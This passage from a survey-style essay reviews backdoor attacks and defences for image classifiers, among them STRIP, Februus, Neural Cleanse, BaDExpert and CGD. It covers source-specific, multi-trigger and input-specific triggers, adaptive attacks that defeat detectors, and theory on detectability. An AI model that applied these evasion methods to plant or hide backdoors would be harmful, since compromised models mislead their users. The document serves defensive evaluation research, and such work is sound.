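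A likely reason is that, at a poisoning rate of 5%, five out of six images with the target label are poisoned (second column), so a method that removes outliers may well remove clean images and keep the poisoned ones. Attacks also get stronger as the poisoning rate rises, which probably explains some of the increase in attack success. The problem is worse on ImageNet-1K, where each class makes up only a thousandth of the data, so most images in the target class are poisoned even at the lowest rate. Attack success on that dataset was between 83.5% and 97.7%, and clean accuracy never exceeded 16%.

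This failure is stronger evidence against using the method at such rates than against the idea that poisoned examples separate from clean ones inside a network. Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably underestimate several defences by running them all on default settings. Still, a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell whether the outliers in a class are the poisoned images or the clean ones.

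The closest test of STRIP's premise involved SCALE-UP, a detector that brightens an image instead of blending others into it. On CIFAR-100, attack success against SCALE-UP rose from 48.6% at the lowest poisoning rate to 84.3% at the highest. This shows that a detector based on stable predictions can become much less effective outside the conditions of its original tests. The result may not extend to STRIP, because a trigger may survive one kind of disturbance and not another.

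The newer defences were no more dependable across data sets. NAD, which retrains a network to erase its backdoor, gave some of the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing. Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, worked well on ImageNet-1K, where it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success at or below 1.4%, but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was at most 13%. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half, so a single good result may be partly due to chance.

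### Premises that remain in use

Recent detectors still rely on several of the old premises, often without the original procedure. The survey by Abad and colleagues includes a 2025 detector, BARBIE, that still relies on separation inside the network; its title describes it as based on "latent separability". The survey also includes several recent methods that reconstruct triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. The 2026 defence of Zhu and colleagues, in which a shallow shortcut absorbs the trigger, rests on an idea related to the old premise that a trigger dominates whatever else the network sees.

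HTell, the 2026 detector by Yu and colleagues, looks for one class with unusually strong responses, so it still relies on the one-label condition and dominance. It does not need the trigger to be small or to have a particular shape, because it never searches for a pattern in the image.

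## Backdoors that do not fit the input-agnostic assumption

If an attacker drops one of the three conditions for an input-agnostic backdoor, a defence that depends on that condition may fail. Researchers usually test this with triggers that work only on certain classes, several triggers in one model, and triggers computed separately for each image.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

Gao and colleagues planted a source-specific backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The trigger was meant to make the model classify images from seven of the ten classes as "horse", and it succeeded on 98.20% of them. It also worked on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, the two classes it was not supposed to affect. Clean accuracy was 85.56%, compared with 88.27% for a model without a backdoor.

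They then computed STRIP's scores for 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two sets of scores had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues did not report a false acceptance rate. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such a backdoor unless the defender has triggered samples, which their threat model rules out. They say the same of Neural Cleanse and SentiNet.

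STRIP has trouble here because the trigger works only when the image around it shows content from a source class. If the defender blends a truck over a triggered cat, the network may no longer recognise the cat, and the trigger may stop working. The prediction then varies from blend to blend, as it does for a clean image. The CIFAR-10 test was probably a mild version of this problem because seven of the ten classes were source classes. Most of the images that STRIP blended in therefore also came from a source class and would have interfered less with the trigger.

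Tang and colleagues tested a backdoor with a single source class. They altered 2.1% of the training data, and the trigger then worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. In their ordinary backdoored networks, by contrast, the trigger was enough by itself. When they put it on random images that belonged to no class, the networks gave at least 98.7% of them the target label.

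A network with a source-specific backdoor has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so its internal features for triggered images look more like those for clean images. This similarity also undermines Activation Clustering, which needs the two sets of features to be separate. Tang and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse, SentiNet, STRIP and Activation Clustering do little to hinder an attacker who knows about them.

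Their defence, SCAn, still looks for two groups within a class but uses all the classes to find them. It treats the features of a face, for example, as the sum of an identity and a variation such as pose or lighting. It estimates the variation from all the classes together, then tests whether two identities explain a class's images much better than a single identity does. The method assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class, which is more plausible for faces or road signs than for a mixture of animals and vehicles. The defender also needs the training data and a small clean set.

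Februus, which does not need the trigger to work on every class, did better than STRIP. Doan and colleagues used 50 of the 170 people in their face-recognition data set as sources. Februus reduced attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%, and the model classified 83.61% of the repaired images correctly. With an input-agnostic trigger on the same data set, Februus had reduced attack success to zero and kept accuracy at 91.78%. A likely reason is that the network now relies on the face as well as the trigger, so the trigger stands out less in the heat map. Doan and colleagues say they could lower attack success further, but only by reducing accuracy.

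The 15.24% and 83.61% add up to almost 99%, so if both figures described the same images, the model would have made other mistakes on only about 1% of them. Since it gets about 9% of clean faces wrong, the accuracy figure may include triggered images of people outside the source group.

Doan and colleagues call Februus the first defence against partial backdoors. Tang and colleagues published SCAn the same year, and *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector that infers both the source and target classes from a trained model. The claim is therefore safer if limited to methods that repair inputs.

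*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes most defences as ineffective against source-specific backdoors. One exception is *T-Miner* (2021), a detector for text classifiers that generates changes to a text, keeps those that move it into another class, and looks for unusual words among them. Of 40 models built with source-specific triggers of one to four words, T-Miner detected 39 with its basic search and all 40 with a broader one.

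Source-specific backdoors are also harder to plant well. In all three image experiments, the trigger also worked on some images from other classes: 12.4% and 19.7% for Gao and colleagues, 12.1% for Tang and colleagues, and up to 17.7% for Doan and colleagues. *CASSOCK* (2022) identifies this as a general weakness of earlier source-specific attacks, which do not easily combine a high success rate on the source classes with little effect on the others.

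### Several triggers in one model

Using several triggers departs less from the input-agnostic assumption, since each one can still be input-agnostic. Gao and colleagues used images of the digits zero to nine as ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each with its own target label. All ten triggers worked every time. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP let through none of the triggered images for most labels and 0.1% for the worst, "airplane". When all ten triggers had the same target label, STRIP separated clean and triggered images perfectly.

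Doan and colleagues ran two similar tests on faces. In one, a Vietnamese flag and a British flag on a person's shirt each made the model predict the same identity. Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.01%. In the other, different triggers targeted different identities, and the success rate after Februus was 0.04%. Accuracy on the repaired images was above 91% in both tests.

These results are unsurprising, because STRIP and Februus examine one image at a time. An image with the British flag contains one strong trigger, even if the model would also respond to others, and neither defence requires knowing which label that trigger leads to.

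Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes across labels, so its result depends on how many labels the attacker targets. In the earlier example with ten labels, the one label with a trigger of size 12 had an anomaly index of 3.8. If the attacker plants triggers of the same size for more labels, replacing the next smallest sizes in the list each time, the index falls to 3.2 with three such labels, 2.1 with four and 0.7 with five. With five backdoored labels, small triggers are no longer unusual for this model and the index is below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags none of the five.

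Gao and colleagues cite a similar limit from the Neural Cleanse experiments. On PubFig, a face data set, the method worked with up to 24 of the 65 labels infected (36.9%). Do and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every label is a target, using all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The anomaly index stayed below 2 for every backdoored model.

Several triggers for one label are less of a problem for Neural Cleanse, because the label still stands out if the search finds just one small pattern that leads to it. Do and colleagues found Neural Cleanse effective against three attacks of this kind.

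### A different trigger for each image

Input-specific triggers remove the property that the original defences relied on most. Nguyen and Tran tested theirs on three data sets:

| Data set | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

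The last column shows that a trigger mostly stops working when moved to another image, though it still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.5 points compared with clean images.

Nguyen and Tran report that the backdoor evaded Neural Cleanse, which found no unusually small pattern for the target label. STRIP's scores for triggered images covered about the same range as those for clean images, because blending changed the content that the trigger had to match. GradCAM's heat maps, which Februus uses to locate the trigger, spread over the image instead of picking it out.

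They also trained a version without the step that discourages reusable triggers. Each image still had its own pattern, but the patterns now worked on other images too. The network's accuracy fell to about 10% when triggers were swapped between images. Neural Cleanse detected this backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43, because the triggers were reusable, even though they did not all look the same.

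Do and colleagues repeated the attack with the same settings and got similar success rates, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on three of their four data sets. They could not explain the disagreement. Perhaps these networks also respond to some small pattern that works on many images, even though the attacker never uses it. STRIP did as badly as Nguyen and Tran had reported, missing more than 90% of the triggered images even at a false rejection rate of 10%.

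### Defences that don't look for a shared trigger

Do and colleagues tried to reconstruct input-specific triggers with Neural Cleanse and three methods that allow a different trigger for each image, but none recovered the original triggers. They then built two filters that clean every image without identifying a trigger.

Variational Input Filtering (VIF) passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns to discard detail while keeping the image recognisable to the classifier, which should also remove the trigger. Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF) adds a second network that generates triggers for the filter to remove. These triggers do not depend on the image, so AIF can work against input-specific triggers only if what the filter learns from input-agnostic ones generalises to them.

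Nguyen and Tran found that a cruder filter, light smoothing, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.65% to 69.30% but left attack success at 99.61%.

The table shows some of Do and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The patch attack used several triggers for one label. For comparison, the table includes NAD, the defence that retrains a network to erase its backdoor.

| Defence | Attack success left, patch triggers | Attack success left, input-specific triggers | Clean accuracy lost, input-specific model |
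|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | 12.63% | 49.52% | 53.43 points |
| NAD | 35.71% | 1.81% | 2.98 points |
| VIF | 2.52% | 3.07% | 7.67 points |
| AIF | 2.37% | 5.30% | 5.28 points |

Both filters worked about as well on input-specific triggers as on patches. NAD did better than both filters on the input-specific attack but left more than a third of the patch attack intact, so neither kind of trigger is harder for every defence.

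In its original CIFAR-10 test, Februus stopped nearly all attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Do and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by 32.67 points even on a model with no backdoor. They attribute this to Februus removing parts of clean images that the classifier needs, but a gap this large between the two tests suggests that their set-ups differed in other ways. The 49.52% is therefore not due to the input-specific trigger alone.

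Filtering can also lower accuracy on clean images, so Do and colleagues proposed classifying each image before and after filtering and rejecting it if the labels differ. With AIF, this missed 5.93% of the images with input-specific triggers and rejected 8.27% of clean ones. That is well above the 1% rejection rate at which Gao and colleagues usually ran STRIP, although STRIP is nearly useless against this attack. Do and colleagues trained their filters on 70% of the standard test set, which for CIFAR-10 means 7,000 clean images, but they report that the filters also work with less data.

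*The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) instead uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features inside the network are active together. A trigger can change these joint activations even if its pattern differs in every image. The paper calls a shared trigger the "Achilles heel" of existing attacks and notes that several attempts to handle partial backdoors still rely mainly on the universal assumption.

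*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says that input-specific triggers still substantially weaken detectors that reconstruct a trigger or expect a fixed one, and argues that any robust evaluation must include them. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) lists five detectors that check individual inputs, including STRIP and SCALE-UP, but describes only Beatrix as covering both universal and sample-specific triggers.

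### Variant attacks and adaptive attacks

All of these attacks change what the backdoor does, but the attacker need not know anything about the defence under test. A variant attack departs from the standard threat model in some fixed way, such as using ten triggers instead of one, while an adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the researchers would have had to change the attack to test a different defence. They would not have had to change the ten digit-shaped triggers, so that attack is a variant.

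The STRIP and Februus papers blur this distinction. Gao and colleagues call their five variants adaptive "to some extent", but took them from the Neural Cleanse evaluation. Doan and colleagues separate the Neural Cleanse variants from attacks by someone with full knowledge of Februus, but call both "complex adaptive attacks". One table under that name lists the flag triggers next to a multi-piece trigger that they designed to strain Februus's repainting step. Someone who reads only the table could easily conclude that Februus had withstood four attacks designed to defeat it, when only one was.

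*T-Miner* says that source-specific attacks do not directly target any component of its defence, and that it tested them because earlier work had shown their importance.

Whether an attack is adaptive also depends on the defence it is used against. Planting a separate trigger for every label is a sensible way to attack Neural Cleanse because it removes the outlier that the method relies on detecting. Against Februus, the same backdoor is only a variant, which Doan and colleagues describe as an adaptive attack on other methods. Nguyen and Tran's attack is an intermediate case. They chose their triggers to break an assumption that many defences share, but did not tailor them to the score or threshold of any one defence. Tang and colleagues explicitly allow their attacker to know the defence strategy, so their source-specific backdoor counts as an informed attack, while the STRIP paper treats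 the same kind of backdoor as an extra case outside its scope.

The main reason to use a fixed set of variants is to compare defences. Gao and colleagues do not say this, but they use their results that way, noting that STRIP detects a large Hello Kitty trigger that reportedly evades Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, and that it handles more target labels than Neural Cleanse. A fixed set also makes it harder for researchers to choose only attacks that suit their own defence. This matters for STRIP because it is widely used. Abad and colleagues rank it as the second most popular baseline in the papers they surveyed.

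The source-specific tests of STRIP and Februus are less comparable than their shared name suggests. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP using seven of ten classes of small photographs and reported how the scores were distributed. Doan and colleagues tested Februus using 50 of 170 people and reported attack success after repair. These results cannot be used to rank the two defences. A proper comparison would need the same data, triggers, source classes and measures.

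A more serious objection is that success against the variants is weak evidence that STRIP would stop an attacker who knows the defence. Ten strong input-agnostic triggers all satisfy STRIP's premise, so if STRIP can detect one, it should detect them all. The test usefully confirms that the method works as designed with several triggers, but it does not include an attacker who tries to raise the scores of triggered images.

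Gao and colleagues treat source-specific backdoors as outside their threat model, but an attacker can still use them. Anyone who reads their paper learns of a kind of backdoor that STRIP appears unable to detect, and can use it without working out a new attack. The limitation is that the backdoor is narrower. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, for example, it will reliably work only for the people the attacker chose as sources before training the model.

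## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows STRIP needs only one trigger that works on every image and still keeps the model's predictions uncertain on copies of the image blended with other images, not ten triggers or a special choice of source classes. To test a defence against such an attacker, researchers have to attempt that attack and measure what the defence still stops.

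### What the test has to show

The attack has to target the assumption the defence relies on. Researchers can check whether it does by measuring the same quantity as the defence, such as STRIP's entropy or Februus's heat map. To remain useful to the attacker, the altered model also needs high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate without the defence. An attack that leaves the measured quantity unchanged only repeats the naive test. If evasion ruins the backdoor, the test shows what the attacker loses by evading the defence, but not how the defence performs against a working attack.

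A defence that relies on one premise alone must fail against an attack that removes that premise completely and keeps the backdoor. A defence can therefore pass a well-aimed test only if the attacker can't remove the premise without weakening the backdoor, or if the defence has another check that the attack didn't affect. Doan and colleagues argue that Februus passes because hiding a trigger weakens it. Gao and colleagues argue that STRIP passes because a further check catches the altered model.

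The usual standard for these tests comes from research on adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works. They got past all thirteen. They argue that this testing can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed and tuned for it. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but it does show that a defence can withstand its designers' own adaptive attacks and still be vulnerable. Five years later, Abad and colleagues judged that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know how the defences work, although 58% of the papers they surveyed consider an adaptive attacker in some form.

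### STRIP: removing the difference in entropy

The linear example suggested that a trigger only just strong enough to work would fail in some blends and so escape STRIP. An obvious way to weaken a trigger is to make it fainter, but this didn't help the attacker when Gao and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. With a 90% transparent trigger, attack success was 99.93%, and STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. This is probably because training gives a fainter trigger more weight.

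To evade STRIP, the attacker trains the model to give clean and triggered images similar scores. Attack success was 99.95%, compared with 100% for an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger, and clean accuracy was 86.61%, compared with 87.34%. A buyer would not notice that loss of accuracy, because the models in the transparency tests, which had the same architecture and training images, ranged from 85.81% to 88.59%.

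The original STRIP test fails against this model. Gao and colleagues show that clean and triggered images have similar score distributions, but they don't give a false acceptance rate. If the distributions were identical, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would miss 99% of triggered ones.

Gao and colleagues then found another sign of tampering: the altered model's scores for clean images no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3.0, close to the ten-class maximum of log₂ 10 (about 3.32). A model could reach 3.0 by giving one class a probability of 35% and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. The ordinary backdoored model with this trigger averaged 1.11. A defender who checks the scores of clean images can therefore reject the altered model before receiving a triggered image. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal scores on GTSRB.

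The STRIP paper counts this as a success for the defence, but the attacker in the test didn't know about the check that caught him. He was trying to make two distributions match, which doesn't require either of them to be near the maximum. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold for the ordinary model was 0.38, so his triggered images scored about eight times as high as they needed to. An attacker who knew about both checks would want scores close to those of an ordinary model. He might not be able to get them without lowering his attack success rate, but the STRIP tests didn't include such an attacker.

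The added check also removes one of STRIP's advantages, which is that the original threshold needs no reference models. To decide that a model's clean scores are abnormally high, the defender has to know what is normal for the task, and average clean scores ran from about 0.19 for digits to 1.11 for CIFAR-10. A score of 3.0 is far outside this range, but an average of 1.6 might come from a tampered model or from an untampered one trained differently. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the check would reject untampered models.

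### Februus: hiding the trigger or overloading the repair

Doan and colleagues tested more kinds of attack than Gao and colleagues did. Some are meant to keep Februus from finding the trigger, and others are meant to make the image hard to repair after Februus finds the trigger.

An attacker who controls training can penalise the network whenever the heat map highlights the trigger. Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian road signs. With a weak penalty, the heat map still highlighted the trigger and Februus removed it. With a strong penalty, both clean accuracy and attack success fell, and the network's average confidence in its predictions dropped below 20%. (With 62 kinds of sign, complete uncertainty would be 1.6%.) Two other ways of training the network to produce misleading heat maps had similar results.

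These results support the idea that it is hard to break the defence's premise without weakening the backdoor. GradCAM builds its map from whatever raises the score of the predicted label, and a trigger has to raise that score to work. But if a network can respond to a trigger in a way that GradCAM represents badly, the backdoor can still work without the trigger being highlighted. Doan and colleagues accept that their adaptive training shows a possibility of evading removal, but say that this leads to further information leaks or a much lower attack success rate.

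The leak Doan and colleagues mean is the low confidence, which a defender could use to spot the altered network. They didn't build or test this check, and as with STRIP, the attacker didn't know about it. They also plot the attack success of the altered networks, apparently without Februus in front of them. The plot shows how much attack success the attacker loses by evading the defence, but not how many triggered signs would get past Februus at a medium penalty, where the backdoor might still work fairly well.

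Another attack leaves the network unchanged and adds noise to the triggered image to mislead the heat map. Noise strong enough to do this also stopped the trigger from working. Doan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who changes only the trigger. They cite the SentiNet researchers' finding that changes confined to a patch just draw the heat map to the patch, and call misleading the heat map this way an open challenge.

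The attacks on the repair step succeeded less often but did more harm to the user. On German road signs, Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note until it covered a quarter of the image. Attack success after repair was 1.93%, and it was zero for smaller notes. But the network classified only 80.61% of the repaired signs correctly, compared with 96.64% for the standard note, because Februus had to fill in so much of the image. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image. If the success and accuracy figures describe the same signs, about 17% were misread as something other than the attacker's target. Februus stopped the targeted attack, but the larger note would still help an attacker who only wanted signs to be misread.

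In a test on faces with a trigger in several separate pieces, Februus reduced attack success from 100% to 0.32% and kept accuracy on triggered images at 91.42%. Its repair network had trained on gaps of random size and position, which probably explains why several gaps at once did little to weaken the defence.

All of these triggers are compact objects, or a few compact pieces, that someone could place in a scene. Doan and colleagues limit their threat model to such triggers and exclude noise patterns. Their attackers know Februus fully but may not spread the trigger over the whole image, which would be the most direct way to violate the defence's premise.

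### BaDExpert: an attack that worked

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, built a detector and then an attack that largely defeated it. The defender copies the suspect model and briefly retrains the copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets much of what it knew about ordinary images but usually keeps the backdoor. If it still agrees with the original model about an input, the input probably carries a trigger. A further copy, retrained on correct labels, loses some of the backdoor and keeps the ordinary skill. The detector's score for an input is

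(confidence of the correctly retrained copy) / (confidence of the wrongly retrained copy),

where both confidences refer to the label that the original model predicts. A low score is suspicious.

The premise is that normal behaviour and the backdoor can be separated, and it doesn't mention the trigger's size or shape. Against twelve ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert had an average AUROC of 99.0%, while STRIP had 70.2%. (AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, so guessing gives 50%.)

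Xie and colleagues first tried six existing attacks that might violate the premise. In one, the target label depended on the image's true class, so the backdoor relied on the model's normal classification ability. Another used a natural trigger in an unpoisoned model. The defence's AUROC stayed between 92.3% and 99.6%. Defences such as Activation Clustering rely on clean and poisoned inputs being separated inside the network, and other work has found that poisoning the training data alone can remove much of that separation.

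One of the six attacks used a fainter version of a blended trigger after the model was deployed. Making the trigger fainter reduced the attack's success rate much faster than it reduced the detector's performance. When the trigger was faint enough to lower the detector's AUROC to 94.4%, the attack worked on only 5% of images.

The attack designed for BaDExpert also changes the trigger after training. The attacker looks for a pattern that activates the backdoor in the original model but not in the copy retrained on wrong labels. Keeping that copy secret gives the defender little protection, because the attacker can make his own. Xie and colleagues found that the attack worked about as well with the attacker's copy as with the defender's when both were trained with the same settings.

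They ran the attack on two models, one with a patch backdoor and one with a blended backdoor, using eight settings for each. The table shows the four settings per model that put more weight on evasion. Trigger size is the sum of the trigger's mask values, as in Neural Cleanse. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels.

| Model's original backdoor | Size of new trigger | Attack success without the defence | BaDExpert's AUROC |
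|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.8 | 20.8% | 93.3% |
| Patch | 16.6 | 61.8% | 80.7% |
| Patch | 36.7 | 82.5% | 65.4% |
| Patch | 59.8 | 94.5% | 57.2% |
| Blended | 11.4 | 11.4% | 63.0% |
| Blended | 32.6 | 72.7% | 61.1% |
| Blended | 44.2 | 83.7% | 47.1% |
| Blended | 59.1 | 96.7% | 36.4% |

With the largest triggers, the attack worked on about 95% of images and the detector did little better than guessing, or worse. At an AUROC of 36.4%, the detector usually rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but would then wrongly accept most ordinary triggers.

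The main text of the paper gives a milder impression. It says that AUROC "becomes as low as 87.0%", but 87.0% is the average over the eight settings for the patch model. The four settings missing from the table, which put less weight on evasion, raise that average because their AUROC was at least 99.8%. But an attacker can try all eight settings and keep the best. The main results table also leaves out the blended model, for which the average was 57.6%. The appendix gives all of these figures and states plainly that the attack can reduce BaDExpert's effectiveness, yet Xie and colleagues conclude that their defence is resilient to adaptive attacks, including this one.

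They point out that to evade detection, the attacker must accept a larger trigger or a lower success rate. The table confirms this, but the largest triggers are not very large. A size of 59.8 corresponds to an opaque square of less than eight by eight pixels, or about 6% of the image. The ordinary blended trigger has an opacity of 20%, so if it covers the whole image, its size on the same scale is about 205. The new trigger may be easier to see because it can be more concentrated, but by the paper's own measure it is smaller than the one the attacker started with.

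### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CGD, a defence for a customer who trains on data from untrusted sources. CGD uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. It treats a training image as suspect if CLIP gives the image's label a low probability, or if the customer's own network gives that label an unusually high probability early in training. CGD then retrains the network to keep what it learned from clean images and unlearn the rest. In the main tests, where the attackers knew nothing about CGD, it reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 0.2%.

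Xu and colleagues also consider attackers who know the method and can change the poisoned images but not the training. They adapted one existing attack to evade each of the two signs. A clean-label attack, whose labels should agree with CLIP's predictions, used a less consistent trigger to lower the network's confidence. Its three versions succeeded on 91.1% to 100% of images without a defence and on 1.0% to 2.4% with CGD. CGD found all the strongly marked poisoned images. It missed some others, but they contained so little of the trigger that they did little to maintain the backdoor. This is good evidence that evading the check conflicts with planting the backdoor, at least for this kind of trigger.

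The attack aimed at CLIP is less informative. It mixed the features of two classes in one image and gave the image the label of a third. Its two versions had success rates of 85.0% and 77.7% without a defence and 0.3% and 1.2% with CGD. Xu and colleagues explain that CLIP confused the two mixed classes with each other but not with the third, so it still rated the false label as unlikely. The premise therefore still held, and the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker made CLIP rate a false label as likely.

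Attacks designed without knowledge of CGD tested that premise better. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, CLIP recognised only 13.4% of the digits, barely better than guessing. After CGD was applied, one ordinary attack still succeeded 100% of the time, while the success rates of two others fell to 0.1% and 8.6%. CGD still worked on Tiny ImageNet when Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output and its accuracy was 7.5%, but that is fifteen times the rate of guessing because the data set has 200 classes. An attacker who knows how CGD works could look for a customer whose images CLIP classifies badly.

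CGD was also tested with a backdoored CLIP. In three cases, neither CLIP's backdoor nor the original one worked on more than 0.6% of images after the defence. These tests used the simple *BadNets* patch as the trigger, which CGD can also detect from the customer's own network, so the backdoor in CLIP hardly mattered. A trigger that only CLIP could expose would have been a harder test.

Zhu and colleagues, whose 2026 defence traps the backdoor in a shallow shortcut, distinguish an ordinary attacker from one who knows the defence exists. The ordinary attacker can change the training data freely but doesn't know the network's architecture or loss function.

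Zhu and colleagues' experiments with ordinary attackers suggest what an attacker who knows the defence might target. The defence uses four extra loss terms to keep the backdoor in the shortcut. With all four, an attack that slightly warps the image succeeded 1.33% of the time on CIFAR-10. Without the term that stops the main network from following what the shortcut has learned, the same attack succeeded 83.64% of the time. Zhu and colleagues explain that a shallow shortcut takes longer to learn a complex trigger reliably, which gives the main network a chance to learn it first. They exclude attacks that adjust the poisoned images during training from their scope, and leave more complex versions of these attacks to future work.

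HTell, also from 2026, is another detector that its own designers broke. They repaired it by probing an earlier layer of the network, but as with STRIP's second check, the attacker may know about the repair too.

### From a failed attack to a robust defence

A successful adaptive attack shows that the defence fails under the conditions in which the attack worked, but a failed attack may mean either that the defence is robust or that the researchers missed a weakness. The more likely they were to miss one, the less the failure should raise confidence in the defence.

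Suppose that, before the test, the chance that a defence is robust is 25%. If it is robust, every attack fails. If it isn't, the researchers' attack fails with probability q. After a failed attack, the probability that the defence is robust is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75q).

The probability rises to 77% if the researchers would find an existing weakness nine times out of ten (q = 0.1), but only to 27% if they would find it one time in ten (q = 0.9). In the second case, the test changes the probability very little. Papers can't report q, but they contain evidence about it.

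In all the tests described here, the defence's designers also designed or chose the attack. They understand the method better than anyone and can find its weak points quickly, as Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did. But designers have little reason to keep searching after a few attacks have failed. If an attack succeeds, they may change the defence before publication or not publish at all, so readers are more likely to see attacks that failed. An outside group that wants to break the defence has the opposite incentive, as the thirteen defences re-examined in 2020 illustrate.

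The amount of searching for a successful attack matters as much as who does it. If Xie and colleagues had stopped after the six existing attacks, they would have reported an AUROC of at least 92.3% and had some reason to call BaDExpert robust. The next attack lowered the AUROC to 36.4%. Gao and colleagues tried one attack on STRIP's entropy measure, using two data sets. Doan and colleagues tried several attacks on the heat map but left attacks that change only the trigger as an open problem. A longer list of results does not always mean a harder test, though. CGD's five adaptive results come from two basic attacks, one of which missed its target.

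Researchers also have to test an attack against the defence they recommend. When they add a check after seeing how the attack behaves, as Gao and colleagues did, the result shows that the enlarged defence can catch an attack designed against the original. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should then get another attempt, this time knowing about the new check. Otherwise any defence can appear to succeed, because an altered model will nearly always differ from a clean one in some way that researchers can find when they have both. For the check to be useful, they also have to fix it in advance and measure how often it flags clean models.

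Researchers can't try every possible attack, but they can make sure the last attacker they test knows every check in the published defence, and they can say how many approaches they tried. They can also report the attacker's best result at a given false rejection rate, which an average over settings would hide.

### When a cost to the attacker counts

Doan et al. and Xie et al. both rely partly on the argument that evasion is possible but puts a heavy burden on the attacker. This can be a good argument, since locks and passwords also work by making attacks difficult, and a defence that cuts attack success to a few per cent is good enough for most purposes. But the argument holds only if the burden matters to the particular attacker.

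A lower attack success rate matters much less if the attacker can try several times, as he can at the face-recognition lock. Lower clean accuracy matters only if the customer notices it, and she has nothing to compare it with unless she has trained a similar model or agreed on a minimum accuracy. Low confidence is even easier to miss, because many applications use only the predicted label. A defender can measure these side effects to detect an attack, but the attacker may know about that check too.

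Researchers disagree most clearly about large triggers. Doan and colleagues argue that a trigger covering a quarter of the image is conspicuous and extremely difficult to use in the real world, and Xie and colleagues consider a larger trigger less stealthy. But Gao and colleagues write that it often doesn't matter whether people can see a trigger, because many systems run without anyone watching, and that a visible trigger such as sunglasses or graffiti can pass as a natural part of the scene. Both views can be right, depending on where the system is used. A guard at a staffed entrance might stop someone with a large coloured square on his face, but nobody may look at a photograph uploaded to an automated identity check. A defence that relies on the trigger being conspicuous therefore works only where a person, or another detector, is looking for it.

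## Whether any defence can withstand a fully informed attacker

Tests show only how well a defence works against attacks that somebody has tried. A proof can cover every attacker, or every defender, within stated limits. The proofs so far reach different conclusions because they concern different tasks for the defender. An attacker with enough control over training can make it practically impossible to tell whether some kinds of model have a backdoor. But a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor or limit its effect without finding it, even if the attacker knows the whole method. The guarantees for removing or limiting backdoors depend on assumptions that image classifiers rarely satisfy.

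### A trigger as one feature among many

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell a trigger from a natural feature. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. But the theorems in that field depend on knowing the shape of the clean data, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, a defender cannot calculate how far from the rest a suspicious point must lie.

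In their example, a training set contains a hundred correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats. An attacker may have pasted in the hats to create a trigger, or the cats may really have been wearing them. If the pasting is good enough, the two training sets could be identical, so a detector would have to give the same result for both. This is an argument from examples, not a theorem. A defender can still treat nine-pixel squares as suspicious, but she then relies on her knowledge of what ordinary photographs contain.

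Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If p examples carry the trigger, they require that, for some fraction a between 0 and 1 and some δ > 0,

s_trigger(ap) ≥ δ + s_other(ap)

for every other feature that exactly p examples have. Here s(k) is a feature's strength at k, the effect of adding one more example with the feature to k others. They reason that a successful attack must raise the model's output from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with p of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's instead. This reasoning doesn't guarantee that the strength is large at ap in particular, which is why their check failed at first in one of eight settings.

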